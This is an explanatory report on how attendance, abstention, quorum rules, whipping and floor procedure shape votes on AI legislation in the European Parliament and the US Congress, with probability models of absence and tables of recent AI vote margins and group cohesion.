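# How far attendance, whipping and floor procedure decide AI legislation in the European Parliament and the US Congress

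## How votes become law in the European Parliament and the US Congress

The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, in 2024. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, and its best-known AI votes have been on a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Whether such a measure passes depends mostly on what the members want. It also depends on who attends, how many votes the rules require, and who decides what comes to a vote and when. Whips, the party officials who count expected votes and press members to attend and follow the party line, can also affect the result. These factors make little difference when the margin is wide, but any of them can change the outcome of a close vote. It is then hard to tell how far the law reflects a firm political majority and how far it reflects low attendance that day.

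### From proposal to law in the EU

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal for a law and sends it to the Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members (MEPs), and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit. Both must adopt an identical text, and the treaties give them up to three rounds, called readings, to do so.

Parliament's work begins in a committee. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's changes to the proposal. The other political groups, which are alliances of national parties that sit together, can each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal. The committee votes on the changes and then decides, by a majority of its members, whether to open talks with the Council based on them.

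According to Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue* (2025), written for Parliament's research service, a committee's decision to open talks is announced to the plenary, the sitting of all 720 members. A tenth of the members, or a committee that gave an opinion on the file, then have until the end of the following day to request a vote. If nobody does, talks start without a plenary vote. Between 2019 and 2024, committees adopted 187 such mandates; opponents challenged 20 of them and defeated none. The plenary can also amend the committee's report itself, in which case the text it adopts becomes the mandate. This happened 93 times.

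The talks, called trilogues, are closed meetings between Parliament, Council and Commission. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, and the negotiators work through a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Once they reach a deal, the committee takes a single vote on it and the plenary takes the final one. Members can still table amendments at that point, but any that passed would force a renegotiation with the Council, so in effect they accept or reject the deal as it stands. If both Parliament and Council approve, the text becomes law.

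In the European Parliament, a handful of votes is more likely to change a law's content in committee, or when the plenary amends the negotiating mandate, than in the final vote. By the final vote, the larger groups have usually helped negotiate the text through their shadow rapporteurs, so a narrow result is less likely. Any earlier change still has to survive trilogue.

If the Council does not accept the European Parliament's first-reading text, it adopts its own, and the file goes to a second reading. Parliament then has three months, or four with an extension, to approve, amend or reject the Council's text. Doing nothing has the same effect as approving it. Amending or rejecting it requires an absolute majority of all members, present or not, which is 361 of 720, so an absence helps the Council's version. If the Council cannot accept all of Parliament's amendments, the two institutions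 negotiate one last time in a joint committee, a stage called conciliation.

Most of that procedure now goes unused. Del Monte reports that 86% of the proposals adopted between 2019 and 2024 passed at first reading. The other 14% passed at "early second reading", where negotiators agree on a text before the Council adopts its formal position, so Parliament only has to confirm it. Third readings had stopped by the 2014–2019 term.

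The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the chairs of the political groups, draws up the plenary's agenda. When the chairs cannot agree, they vote, and each chair's vote is weighted by the size of the group. According to the European Parliament's user's guide, *The Plenary* (2024), the full Parliament adopts the agenda at the opening of each session, and a committee, a group or a tenth of the members can propose one change to it. After that, a group or a twentieth of the members (36) can still move to postpone a vote or to send a file back to committee.

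### From bill to law in the US

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives with 435 members and the Senate with 100. Any member can introduce a bill, which then goes to a committee. Most bills never get a vote there, because the majority party chairs every committee and a chair can decline to take up a bill.

After most contested bills leave a House committee, the Rules Committee, whose majority members answer in practice to the Speaker, writes a "rule", a short resolution that sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The House votes on the rule before it takes up the bill. If the rule fails, the bill stalls, however many members support it. Since the minority party routinely votes against rules, a few unhappy members of the majority can block a bill that would have passed comfortably.

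The House can get round this in two ways. It can suspend its rules and pass a bill by two-thirds of those voting, which suits uncontroversial measures, or 218 members can sign a discharge petition to force a bill out of committee against the leadership's wishes. Otherwise the Speaker and the majority leadership decide what the House votes on. Once the rule passes, the House debates the bill and votes by simple majority, first on the permitted amendments and then on the whole bill.

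In the Senate, the majority leader decides which bills to call up, but the minority has far more power to stop them. Senators can filibuster a bill by refusing to end debate, and ending debate (cloture) takes 60 votes. Mesa points out in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that 41 senators can therefore block a bill that a majority supports. They no longer have to keep talking on the floor; an objection is enough. After cloture, the bill needs only a simple majority. Reconciliation, a budget procedure for tax and spending bills, avoids the 60-vote requirement but strictly limits what a bill can contain.

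The Senate's 60-vote threshold is not in the Constitution, and a simple majority of senators could remove it by setting a new precedent, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. It survives for ordinary bills because every majority so far has wanted to be able to use it when next in the minority.

The House and Senate must then pass the same text, and the President signs or vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Each Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not become law by the end lapse. Every AI bill now pending will therefore lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, and would have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

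### What counts as a vote

MEPs normally vote by show of hands. The President of the sitting uses electronic voting when the result looks doubtful, and a political group or 36 MEPs can request a roll-call vote, in which Parliament publishes how each MEP voted. The final vote on a report is nearly always by roll call, but votes on amendments often are not, so for some close amendments nobody can tell how each MEP voted.

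In a roll call, an MEP can vote for, vote against or abstain. HowTheyVote.eu, a website that republishes the results, adds a fourth category, "did not vote", for members who took no part. Abstaining differs politically from staying away because it is a public choice, but the two have the same effect in an ordinary vote. The treaty chapter *Institutional and Financial Provisions* makes a majority of the votes cast the default, and the European Parliament (2025) counts only votes for and against under Rule 194 of its rulebook. With F votes for and A against, a simple majority requires F > A and an absolute majority requires F ≥ 361, regardless of A.

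A quorum is the minimum attendance for a valid vote. In the European Parliament it is a third of the members, or 240, but the requirement applies only if at least 39 members ask for a check before voting begins. If the President then finds that too few members are present, the vote moves to the next sitting. Otherwise the result stands, however few members took part.

The US Constitution sets a higher quorum, a majority of each chamber, which is 218 members in a full House and 51 in a full Senate. Like the European Parliament, both chambers presume a quorum is present until someone questions it. They also settle much of their business by voice vote, but a fifth of those present can demand a recorded vote.

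In the House, a member can vote yea, nay or "present". A "present" vote counts towards the quorum but for neither side, so it works much like an abstention in the European Parliament. Members who don't vote are recorded as "not voting", whether they were ill, travelling or elsewhere in the building.

Senators have the same options but seldom vote "present". When they do, it is often to offset a colleague's absence. In October 2018 Senator Lisa Murkowski, who opposed Brett Kavanaugh's appointment to the Supreme Court, voted "present" so that Steve Daines, a supporter, could attend a family wedding. The Senate confirmed Kavanaugh by 50 votes to 48, the same margin as if both had voted. A tied vote fails in the House, but the Vice President can break a tie in the Senate.

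### Who holds the seats

The European Parliament published its official seat count when the present term opened in July 2024. Members have since moved between groups, and the later figures come from the Wikipedia article *Tenth European Parliament* as of May 2026.

| Political group | Position | July 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | centre-right | 188 | 185 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | centre-left | 136 | 135 |
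| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | right-wing populist | 84 | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | national conservative | 78 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | liberal | 77 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | green and regionalist | 53 | 53 |
| The Left | left-wing | 46 | 46 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | far right | 25 | 27 |
| Non-attached members | none | 33 | 30 |
| Vacant | | 0 | 1 |

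No group comes near 361 seats alone, so every majority is a coalition, and more than one is currently possible. CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, puts the alliance of EPP, S&D and Renew behind around 85% of plenary votes. Those three groups held 397 seats in May 2026. The EPP can also turn to the three groups on its right, as it has on migration and on cutting back sustainability rules. Together those four held 378 seats, 17 more than an absolute majority, so the absence of fewer than one in twenty of their members could leave them short of it. The EPP can also lose, as it did in January 2026, when the far left, the Greens, the far right and some rebels from the centre voted to refer the EU's trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur to the EU's Court of Justice. A forecaster therefore has to ask which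 coalition will form on an AI file before asking which of its members will be absent.

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress in November 2026, and their majorities will be larger than the Republican ones they replace. Voters elected 220 Republicans and 215 Democrats to the House in 2024, and Republicans held the Senate by 53 to 47. Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, counted 260 Democratic seats in the new House with two races open, which leaves 173 for Republicans. Both open seats are in Louisiana and go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). The new Senate will have 44 Republicans and a Democratic caucus of 56, including two independents.

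If everyone attended and the other party voted as a bloc, House Republicans after the 2024 election could lose two of their own members and still win a simple-majority vote. Under the same conditions, House Democrats will be able to lose at least 42 in January. Senate Democrats will be able to lose five, Stevenson calculates in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*; losing a sixth would produce a tie, which a Republican Vice President could break against them. Casey Burgat, a specialist on Congress whom Stevenson interviewed, expects influence to move "from individual holdouts to groups of them".

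So a single absence or rebellion will probably decide fewer floor votes in Congress in 2027 and 2028 than it could in the previous two years. Cloture and veto overrides are harder tests for an AI bill. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 needed for cloture, and 11 senators and up to 30 representatives short of overriding a veto by President Trump. Even cloture votes need not be close. Sarah Binder, a political scientist, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might well attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit in the ideological centre.

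### Contingent, predictable and lasting results

People who argue about close votes tend to conflate whether the result was contingent, whether somebody could have predicted it, and whether it lasted. A result is contingent if a small and plausible change in circumstances would have reversed it. The three questions can have different answers, as an invented vote shows.

Suppose the European Parliament is amending its mandate for a new AI law, and one amendment would make companies register any AI system they use to hire people. It passes by 310 votes to 309, with 20 abstentions and 80 members not voting. One opponent of the register missed the vote because her train to Strasbourg was late. If she had voted, the count would have been 310 to 310, and the amendment would have failed because a tie is not a majority. Her absence was pivotal, meaning that changing it alone would have changed the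 result. If nothing else that day would have changed in response, the result was contingent.

The amendment then goes to trilogue, where nearly every government in the Council dislikes the register. At the third meeting, Parliament's negotiators give it up in return for higher fines. The late train decided the vote but had almost no effect on the final law, unless the higher fines count. This is a reason to look at what negotiators traded away as well as what they kept.

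In another version of the story, the winning side's whips counted carefully before the vote. A dozen more members were uneasy about the register but willing to back it if necessary, and the whips let them abstain because the numbers looked safe. If the missing opponent had walked in, the whips would have called on two or three of the dozen. The score is still 310 to 309, but anyone who knew the whips' count could have predicted the result the day before. The result was also robust, in the sense that most plausible versions of that afternoon end the same way.

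A contingent result can also be predictable. If a rail strike had been in the news all week, a forecaster could have predicted that a member would miss the vote, but the outcome would still have depended on the strike.

If the register survives trilogue and becomes law, companies will hire people to file the entries and a regulator will build the database. A few years later, scrapping the register would annoy more people than keeping it. The register would then be path-dependent, meaning that its early adoption makes its continuation more likely, and one late train would have shaped policy for years. But if the Council had wanted a register all along and would have insisted on one in trilogue, the law would have contained it even if the train had been on time.

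## When absences can change a result, and who stays away

The late train in the invented example mattered because the two sides were one vote apart. Few real votes are that close, but around a hundred of the 720 MEPs take no part in a typical roll call. Whether they change the result depends on the margin and, even more, on how many of them come from the same side.

### How big a lead absence can overturn

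Suppose that, under a simple majority, *a* members favour a measure and *b* members oppose it. Each supporter turns up with probability *p* and each opponent with probability *q*, and nobody's attendance depends on anybody else's. The supporters' expected lead is

*pa* − *qb*

and the variance of that lead is

*ap*(1 − *p*) + *bq*(1 − *q*).

The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the size of a typical swing away from the expected lead.

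With 720 members and 85% attendance on both sides, the variance is 720 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 91.8, so a typical swing is about 9.6 votes. If 365 members favour the measure and 355 oppose it, the expected lead is 8.5 votes, a little less than one typical swing, and the larger side loses about 19% of the time. (The figure is nearer 20% if the larger side is trying to pass something, because a tie fails, and 17% if it is trying to block something.)

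| Split | Attendance, larger side | Attendance, smaller side | Expected lead | Chance that the larger side loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365–355 | 85% | 85% | 8.5 | 19% |
| 370–350 | 85% | 85% | 17 | 4% |
| 380–340 | 85% | 85% | 34 | 0.02% |
| 365–355 | 82.5% | 87.5% | −9.5 | 84% |
| 370–350 | 82.5% | 87.5% | −1 | 54% |
| 380–340 | 82.5% | 87.5% | 16 | 5% |

Random absence can threaten a lead of ten seats but almost never a lead of forty. Uneven absence is much more dangerous. Overall attendance in the lower half of the table is almost the same as in the upper half, but in the 370–350 case about 65 members of the larger side are absent, compared with 44 of the smaller, and the larger side is slightly more likely to lose than win.

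If the larger side has *a* members and the smaller side has *b*, their attendance rates average *m*, and the larger side's rate is lower by *g*, then the larger side's expected lead is *m*(*a* − *b*) − *g*(*a* + *b*)/2. In a chamber of 720, each percentage point of gap shifts the lead by 3.6 votes toward the side with better attendance. At 85% average attendance, a 370–350 majority has an expected lead of 17 votes if both sides attend at the same rate. A gap of 4.7 points eliminates that lead if the majority attends worse, and a five-point gap roughly doubles it to 35 if the majority attends better.

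Members' attendance isn't independent, though. A national party congress or a cancelled flight can keep much of a delegation away at once. If members always attended or stayed away in blocks of five, the variance would be five times as large, and the 370 would lose about 21% of the time instead of 4%, even with equal attendance on both sides. Habitual absence has the opposite effect, because a member who almost never votes adds little uncertainty. Anyone counting votes can leave that member out from the start.

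Members who are unhappy with their side's position can also abstain or vote with the other side. An absence or abstention reduces their side's margin by one vote, while a switch reduces it by two because the other side gains that vote. A whip who cannot win a rebel's support therefore has good reason to accept an absence.

Swings are smaller in the US House because attendance is usually higher. In 2026, 7 of 430 members missed the vote on a marine conservation bill and 15 of 433 missed one on a proposed constitutional amendment, according to the Congressional Record. Attendance averaged about 97% across those two votes, though it is sometimes lower. At that rate, a typical swing is 3.6 votes if everyone who attends votes with their party. The 220–215 Republican majority elected in 2024 has an expected lead of just under five votes and would fail to pass a bill about 11% of the time. The much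 larger Democratic majority that takes over in January would essentially never lose a party-line vote because of absences.

The same arithmetic applies to a recorded result. If a measure passed with a lead of *L* and *N* members missed the vote, their absence could have decided it only if *N* is at least *L*. Even then, at least (*N* + *L*)/2 of the absentees must have been opponents. Suppose the European Parliament adopts an amendment by 315 votes to 304, with 21 abstentions and 80 members not voting. For full attendance to reverse the result, at least 46 of the 80 would have had to be opponents. If each was equally likely to be on either side, the chance of that is about 11%. Simply comparing the lead with the number of absentees will therefore overestimate how often absence decides a vote.

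A 2026 House vote on household energy rules shows that the result can depend on which members are absent. The Homeowner Energy Freedom Act passed by 210 votes to 199, with one member voting "present", according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of February 25, 2026* (2026). All 210 supporters were Republicans, and one Republican joined 198 Democrats in voting no. Based on the seats each party won in 2024, up to 16 Democrats and up to nine Republicans were missing. If 11 of those Democrats had turned up and voted no, and nobody else had turned up, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. If everyone had turned up and voted with their party, it would still have passed by three or four votes.

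### Why members miss votes

Absences can fall more heavily on one side by chance, or because its members have more reason to stay away. In *Incentives for non-participation*, a study of the British House of Commons, Fazekas and Hansen borrow a distinction between simple absence, such as illness or a trip, and deliberate absence, which lets a member avoid taking a position. Deliberate absence does a member less political harm than open rebellion, and it is the kind likely to cluster on one side.

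The two main theories of why legislators miss votes make opposite predictions about close votes. The first treats a legislator like a citizen deciding whether to go to the polls. In the standard formula, the value of voting is *πB* − *C* + *D*, where *π* is the chance of casting the deciding vote, *B* the benefit of getting the preferred policy, *C* the burden of turning up and *D* the satisfaction of taking part. A close vote raises *π*, so attendance should rise. The second theory comes from the political scientist David Mayhew, who argued in 1974 that members of Congress care more about taking positions their constituents like than about the policy itself. Close votes tend to be controversial, and on a controversial bill any recorded vote will annoy somebody, so attendance should fall.

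For the European Parliament, most of the evidence favours the first theory. *Competing Principals and Non-Vote Decisions in the European Parliament* (Font, 2020) covers the final votes on 395 EU laws between 2009 and 2014, about 200,000 individual decisions. MEPs sign an attendance register, so Font could separate members who attended but did not vote from those who were absent. About 7% of the members present did not vote, twice as many as formally abstained. The non-voting rate differed little between political groups, from 6.3% in the EPP to 8.8% in the ECR.

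An MEP answers both to a national party, which controls whether they can stand again, and to a political group, which hands out reports and committee posts. Font estimated that a member who was present had a 4% chance of not voting when the two took the same side and a 21% chance when they took opposite sides. A member caught between them can avoid casting a vote that either could punish, and can always claim to have missed the vote by accident.

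The 21% is an average, and the rate varied greatly with how close the vote was. Font scored each vote from zero (nobody opposed) to one (an even split). On the most one-sided votes, members whose party and group disagreed were absent about 34% of the time, against 5% for members whose party and group agreed. On the closest votes, both figures fell to about 3%. MEPs seem to avoid a conflict of loyalties mainly when their vote isn't needed, so absence rates on lopsided votes will overstate how many members would miss a close one.

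The 3% estimate is less certain. Font used the actual margin as a proxy for the margin members expected, and looked only at final votes on measures that passed. Few of those votes were close, so the estimate for a tied vote rests on little data. The study excluded amendments, where narrow results are more likely. Even if the estimate is right, 3% of 640 members present is about 19 people, in addition to everyone who never signed in, which is more than enough to decide a vote with a margin of one or two.

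Abdul Noury had already found the effect of closeness in 2004, using roll calls from 1989 to 1999. He also found that MEPs were more likely to vote when they were more likely to be on the winning side, which is odd if their only motive is to change the result. Perhaps members like to be seen winning, or larger groups are better at getting their members to vote.

Recorded abstentions follow a similar pattern. Yordanova and Mühlböck (2017), in *When legislators choose not to decide*, found that MEPs in the 2004–2009 Parliament abstained strategically when their national party, their group and their country's minister in the Council held different positions. That matters for AI law because the minister will already have taken a position on the same text. When Font counted abstaining and not voting together, the results were broadly the same. So an AI measure that splits national parties from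 their groups will probably lose votes to both abstention and non-voting, even if hardly anyone votes against the group.

The American evidence is more mixed. Cohen and Noll reported in 1991 that members of Congress missed fewer votes when the result was likely to be close, and two later teams agreed. Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders criticised Cohen and Noll for studying a single issue at a single point in time, since members' attendance also changes over the electoral cycle. Their 1999 paper, *Rational Abstention and the Congressional Vote Choice*, modelled whether to vote and how to vote as one decision, using the House of 1995–96. It found no effect of closeness, but members who lived far from Washington missed more votes, especially on Mondays and Fridays.

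That null result may be due more to the period studied than to Congress in general. Boudreaux, Coats and Walia (2011) point out that Republicans then had 26 more seats than Democrats, so few votes were likely to be close. In later work, Rothenberg and Sanders found that members did occasionally miss votes whose result they could have changed.

The strongest evidence for Mayhew's side comes from the American states. Brown and Goodliffe (2017), in *Why do Legislators Skip Votes?*, collected 2.9 million individual votes by 4,392 state legislators. The legislators missed about 5% of floor votes on average, and were more likely to miss close or high-profile ones. Most states require everyone in the chamber to vote, so a legislator who wants to avoid taking a position usually has to leave the floor. Brown and Goodliffe suggest that these legislators cared more about reelection than about influencing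 policy.

That finding cannot simply be applied to Congress or the European Parliament. Many state legislators work part-time, with short sessions and other jobs. Party leaders in the US House can also keep a doubtful bill off the floor, so a member who skips a close vote may know that the leadership has enough votes. Still, the dataset is very large and gives good reason not to assume that absentees always return for close votes.

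The effect of absences also depends on which side attends less, and the findings differ by chamber. In Congress, several studies found that majority-party representatives miss more votes than minority-party ones, which erodes a narrow lead. In the British Commons between 1997 and 2015, Fazekas and Hansen found that government members were absent less often than the opposition, though the difference shrank as an election approached. Brown and Goodliffe's state data also show the majority attending better. A comfortable majority can miss more votes without losing, so the congressional finding may not hold when the lead is four or five seats.

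### Attendance in 2025 and 2026

Participation in the European Parliament's roll calls rose from 80.6% in 2004 to 88.7% in 2014, according to figures Font cites, and has stayed near that level since. Brussels Signal's *No show*, which uses data from the tracking site WheresMyMEP.eu, puts MEPs' recent average between 82% and 87%, depending on the group. The site counts an abstention as attendance and a failure to vote as absence, even if the member was in the building. The Left had the lowest group average, at 83.4%, compared with 87.5% for the EPP and 89% for the Greens.

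A few members lower their group's average attendance. Péter Magyar, then the leader of the Hungarian opposition, took part in 36 of 1,945 roll calls over 180 days, or 1.85%. Other members of his party, Tisza, took part in around 20%. Tisza won seven seats in 2024, and all seven members sat with the EPP, so the group lost about five votes on an average roll call through their absences. Five votes could well matter on a contested AI amendment, but a whip or forecaster could have subtracted them months in advance.

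The best and worst of these group averages are less than six points apart. Every majority combines several groups, so the gap between two competing sides will usually be smaller. The final vote on the AI omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed and simplified parts of the AI Act, gives a rough idea of how much smaller. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists non-voters by group. In the EPP and the three groups to its right, 35 of 377 members (9.3%) did not vote. In S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left, 27 of 311 (8.7%) did not vote.

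If those two blocs had opposed each other that day, with the non-attached members siding with the left, the right would have won by 342 votes to 312, compared with 377 to 341 at full attendance. Absences would have cut its lead from 36 to 30. The difference in attendance between the two sides was far smaller than the five-point gap that would defeat a 370–350 majority.

Absence varied more between political groups in March 2024, when Parliament adopted the AI Act, than in 2026. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* shows that 8 of The Left's 37 members and 13 of the 49 non-attached members did not vote, compared with 10 of S&D's 140. Chance would not easily produce differences that large, whereas the 2026 differences are about what random absence would produce. Absence also varied by country. Six of Romania's 33 members missed each vote, while only two of Spain's 59 missed the 2024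 vote and none of Sweden's 21 missed the 2026 vote.

Both AI votes were foregone conclusions, so neither shows what each group's attendance would have been in a close vote. If Font is right, absence would have been lower, and probably more even across the groups, because members with a reason to stay away would have had to attend.

All 100 US senators voted on the data-centre bill on 30 September 2026, five weeks before the midterms, according to the tally in Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Elections ought to increase absences in Congress, since members want to be at home campaigning, but both parties wanted to campaign on this bill. That probably made missing the vote harder to explain than voting yes or no.

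### Pairing and proxy voting

Pairing is one of the two main ways legislatures stop an absence from affecting the result. Two members on opposite sides agree that if one has to be away, the other won't vote. The margin is then the same as if both had voted, so a government with a small majority can be about as safe as one with a large majority.

In the Commons, party whips arrange pairs informally, and Fazekas and Hansen note that outsiders cannot tell which absentees are paired. Published results therefore don't distinguish an absence offset by one on the other side from one that changed the margin.

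Pairing depends on trust. In July 2018 Brandon Lewis, the chairman of the Conservative Party, voted in two close Brexit divisions despite being paired with Jo Swinson, a Liberal Democrat who had just had a baby. His votes didn't change either result, but the row helped persuade the Commons to try proxy voting for new parents the following January.

In 2018, Murkowski voted "present" to offset Daines's absence, an arrangement Congress calls a live pair. Live pairs are rare because the member who stays has to give up a recorded vote to help an opponent. Absent members most need a partner when the vote is close, but that is also when party leaders have strong reason to stop anyone from volunteering.

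The European Parliament is badly suited to pairing because it has no fixed government and opposition. Two MEPs who disagree about one amendment may agree about the next, and they may vote on hundreds in a week.

Proxy voting is simpler. The absent member authorises a colleague to cast the vote. The US House allowed it from May 2020 because of the pandemic, and one member could vote for up to ten absent colleagues, following exact instructions from each. Republican leaders sued to stop it and lost. Members of both parties later used it for reasons largely unrelated to illness, and the new Republican majority ended it in January 2023.

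Members argued about proxy voting again in 2025, this time for new parents. In February, Brittany Pettersen, a Colorado Democrat, flew to Washington with her four-week-old son to vote on the Republican budget plan, which passed 217 to 215. She and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican who also had a baby while in office, wanted members to be able to vote by proxy for 12 weeks around a birth. Speaker Mike Johnson argued that proxy voting was unconstitutional and would spread to other excuses.

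Luna collected the 218 signatures for a discharge petition. The leadership then tried to block it with a clause in a rule covering unrelated bills, but on 1 April nine Republicans joined the Democrats to defeat that rule by 222 to 206. Johnson sent the House home for the week. A few days later he and Luna settled on a more formal version of the live pair, which ended the proxy proposal. Pettersen objected that this left the problem unsolved. Her objection is sound, because under a live pair a new parent needs an opponent's goodwill in the votes that one seat could decide.

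It makes sense that this fight broke out in a closely divided House. One missing opponent decides a vote when the supporters lead by exactly one. With a 220–215 split, 97% attendance and strict party voting, supporters have a one-vote lead about 6% of the time. In a European Parliament split 370–350 with 85% attendance, they have one about 1% of the time.

The European Parliament has a similar dispute over proxy voting, but it is mostly about law rather than party advantage. The EU's Electoral Act of 1976 requires MEPs to vote individually and in person, so Parliament cannot introduce proxies by changing its own rules. In November 2025 it voted by a large majority to propose amending the Act so that a member could nominate a colleague to vote for her for up to three months before a birth and six months after. The change still needs the agreement of every government and approval in each member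 state. Proxies for a handful of members would seldom change a result by themselves, but they would remove one of the few kinds of absence that nobody chooses for political reasons.

### Margins on AI measures since 2023

On most AI measures that have reached a recorded plenary or floor vote since 2023, absentees could not have changed the result even if they had all voted the same way.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained or "present" | Not voting | Could absentees have changed the result? |
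|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, AI Act negotiating mandate, June 2023 | 499 | 28 | 93 | about 85 | No |
| European Parliament, AI Act, March 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 | 87 | No |
| US House, TAKE IT DOWN Act, April 2025 (two-thirds needed) | 409 | 2 | 0 | 22 | No |
| US House, budget bill containing the state-law moratorium, May 2025 | 215 | 214 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| US Senate, amendment removing the moratorium, July 2025 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
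| European Parliament, AI omnibus, first position, 2026 | 569 | 45 | 23 | about 80 | No |
| European Parliament, AI omnibus, final vote, June 2026 | 423 | 57 | 174 | 64 | No |
| US House, data-centre cost bill, September 2026 (two-thirds needed) | 417 | 3 | – | about 13 | No |
| US Senate, cloture on the same bill, September 2026 (60 needed) | 57 | 43 | 0 | 0 | No |

The AI Act passed by a margin of 477 votes. If all 87 non-voters and all 49 who abstained had voted against it, it would still have passed, 523 to 182.

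The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 569 votes for the first position on the omnibus, and the final text got 146 fewer. The drop came mostly from abstentions, which rose from 23 to 174, mainly in the groups to the right of the EPP. Absence doesn't explain it, since more members took part in the second vote than in the first. Even if everyone who abstained or stayed away had voted against the final text, it would have passed by 423 votes to 295.

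The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. The House vote was lopsided, and the Senate had already passed the bill by unanimous consent, which allows a measure to pass without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. A single absence could in principle change the result there if the missing senator would have objected, but leaders check with every senator's office beforehand, and an absent senator can ask a colleague to object.

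For the American votes that needed more than a simple majority, absences should be compared with the shortfall from the required threshold, not with the gap between the yes and no votes. The constitutional amendment that 15 representatives missed in 2026 got 212 votes to 206, a margin smaller than the number of absentees. But the motion needed two-thirds of those voting, or 279 of 418, so it was 67 votes short and would have failed even with full attendance.

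The data-centre bill met that test in the House but then failed a different one in the Senate. It would require states to consider, but not adopt, rules making large electricity users such as AI data centres pay for the grid upgrades they cause. House leaders brought it up under the fast-track procedure, which requires a two-thirds majority, according to CBS News' *House passes bill to shield Americans from data center energy costs*, and all but three of the members voting supported it.

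Two weeks later, 57 senators, including four Democrats, voted to take up the bill, and 43 voted against. Supporters were three votes short of the 60 needed for cloture. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" because it was voluntary, while Republicans accused Democrats of denying them a win before an election. Since no senator was absent, better attendance could not have helped the bill's supporters, who needed to persuade three opponents or change the bill.

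Of the nine votes, only the House vote of May 2025 was close enough for absentees to have changed the result. One more vote against would have produced a tie, and two members were absent. Both were Republicans, though, so their votes would probably have widened the margin.

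## How political groups hold together in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament can't be counted on to vote with their side, which calculations based only on absence ignore. A coalition of 380 members facing 340 will almost never lose through random absence, but it fails if 20 of its members switch sides.

Switching is a real risk because the groups are loose alliances of national parties. In *Analysing political dynamics in the new European Parliament*, Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026) counted 203 national parties among the MEPs of July 2025. Only 12 had more than ten MEPs, and 83 had one.

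### What group leaders can and cannot do

Group leaders hand out reports and committee posts, influence who speaks in debates, and tell members how to vote. Before each voting session, the group circulates a list with a recommendation on every amendment. A member may face several hundred votes in a week and know only a few of the files well, so most follow the list as much for convenience as out of obedience.

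Group leaders have no good way to deal with a member who refuses to follow the group's line. The Electoral Act of 1976 frees MEPs from binding instructions, and an expelled member keeps their seat. Expelling a whole national delegation is worse for the group, which loses the delegation's votes and the money and posts that come with them. The EPP argued for years over Hungary's Fidesz, which left in 2021 when the group changed its rules to let it exclude an entire party.

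A national party has a stronger hold on its MEPs than their political group does, because the party controls reselection and, in many countries, a candidate's place on the list. It can also offer a career at home, where many MEPs eventually want to work.

Simon Hix tested whether national parties or European political groups usually prevail in *Parliamentary Behavior with Two Principals* (2002). He compared roll calls with a survey of MEPs' own opinions and with their parties' positions, and found that national party policy influenced their votes most. Thorsten Faas reached a similar conclusion in *To Defect or Not to Defect?* (2003), which found that MEPs were more likely to break with their group when national party leaders controlled candidate selection and closely monitored their members in Brussels.

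Defections therefore tend to come a delegation at a time, and anyone counting votes should ask what each national party wants before worrying about individual rebels. (Some members caught between party and group simply don't vote, as Font found.)

The groups vote together often despite the strength of national parties because the delegations in each group mostly agree. They also negotiate the group's line among themselves before the vote, and the largest delegations have the most say. Since members who already agree don't need a whip, a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of the leaders' power. That power is visible only when a national party and its group want different things.

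### Measuring cohesion on the two AI laws

The usual measure of cohesion in the European Parliament is the agreement index, which Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland popularised. Take the group's votes for, votes against and abstentions, find the largest of the three, subtract half of the other two, and divide by the total:

agreement index = (*M* − ½(*T* − *M*)) / *T*

Here *M* is the largest of the three numbers and *T* is their sum. A unanimous group gets 1, a group split evenly between for and against gets 0.25, and a group split into three equal parts gets 0. If *s* is the share taking the most popular option, the formula reduces to (3*s* − 1)/2, so each percentage point of dissent lowers the index by 0.015.

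In the March 2024 vote on the AI Act, 153 EPP members voted for, one voted against and four abstained, which gives (153 − 2.5)/158, or 0.95. The table applies the formula to the votes HowTheyVote.eu lists for that day and for the AI omnibus. The three figures in each cell are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Political group | AI Act, March 2024 | Index | AI omnibus, June 2026 | Index |
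|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 153 / 1 / 4 | 0.95 | 167 / 0 / 1 | 0.99 |
| S&D | 129 / 0 / 1 | 0.99 | 114 / 4 / 11 | 0.83 |
| Renew Europe | 80 / 2 / 7 | 0.85 | 57 / 0 / 11 | 0.76 |
| Greens/EFA | 58 / 6 / 0 | 0.86 | 35 / 2 / 9 | 0.64 |
| ECR | 38 / 8 / 13 | 0.47 | 13 / 0 / 62 | 0.74 |
| The Left | 4 / 21 / 4 | 0.59 | 8 / 31 / 2 | 0.63 |
| Identity and Democracy (dissolved 2024) | 41 / 1 / 11 | 0.66 | – | – |
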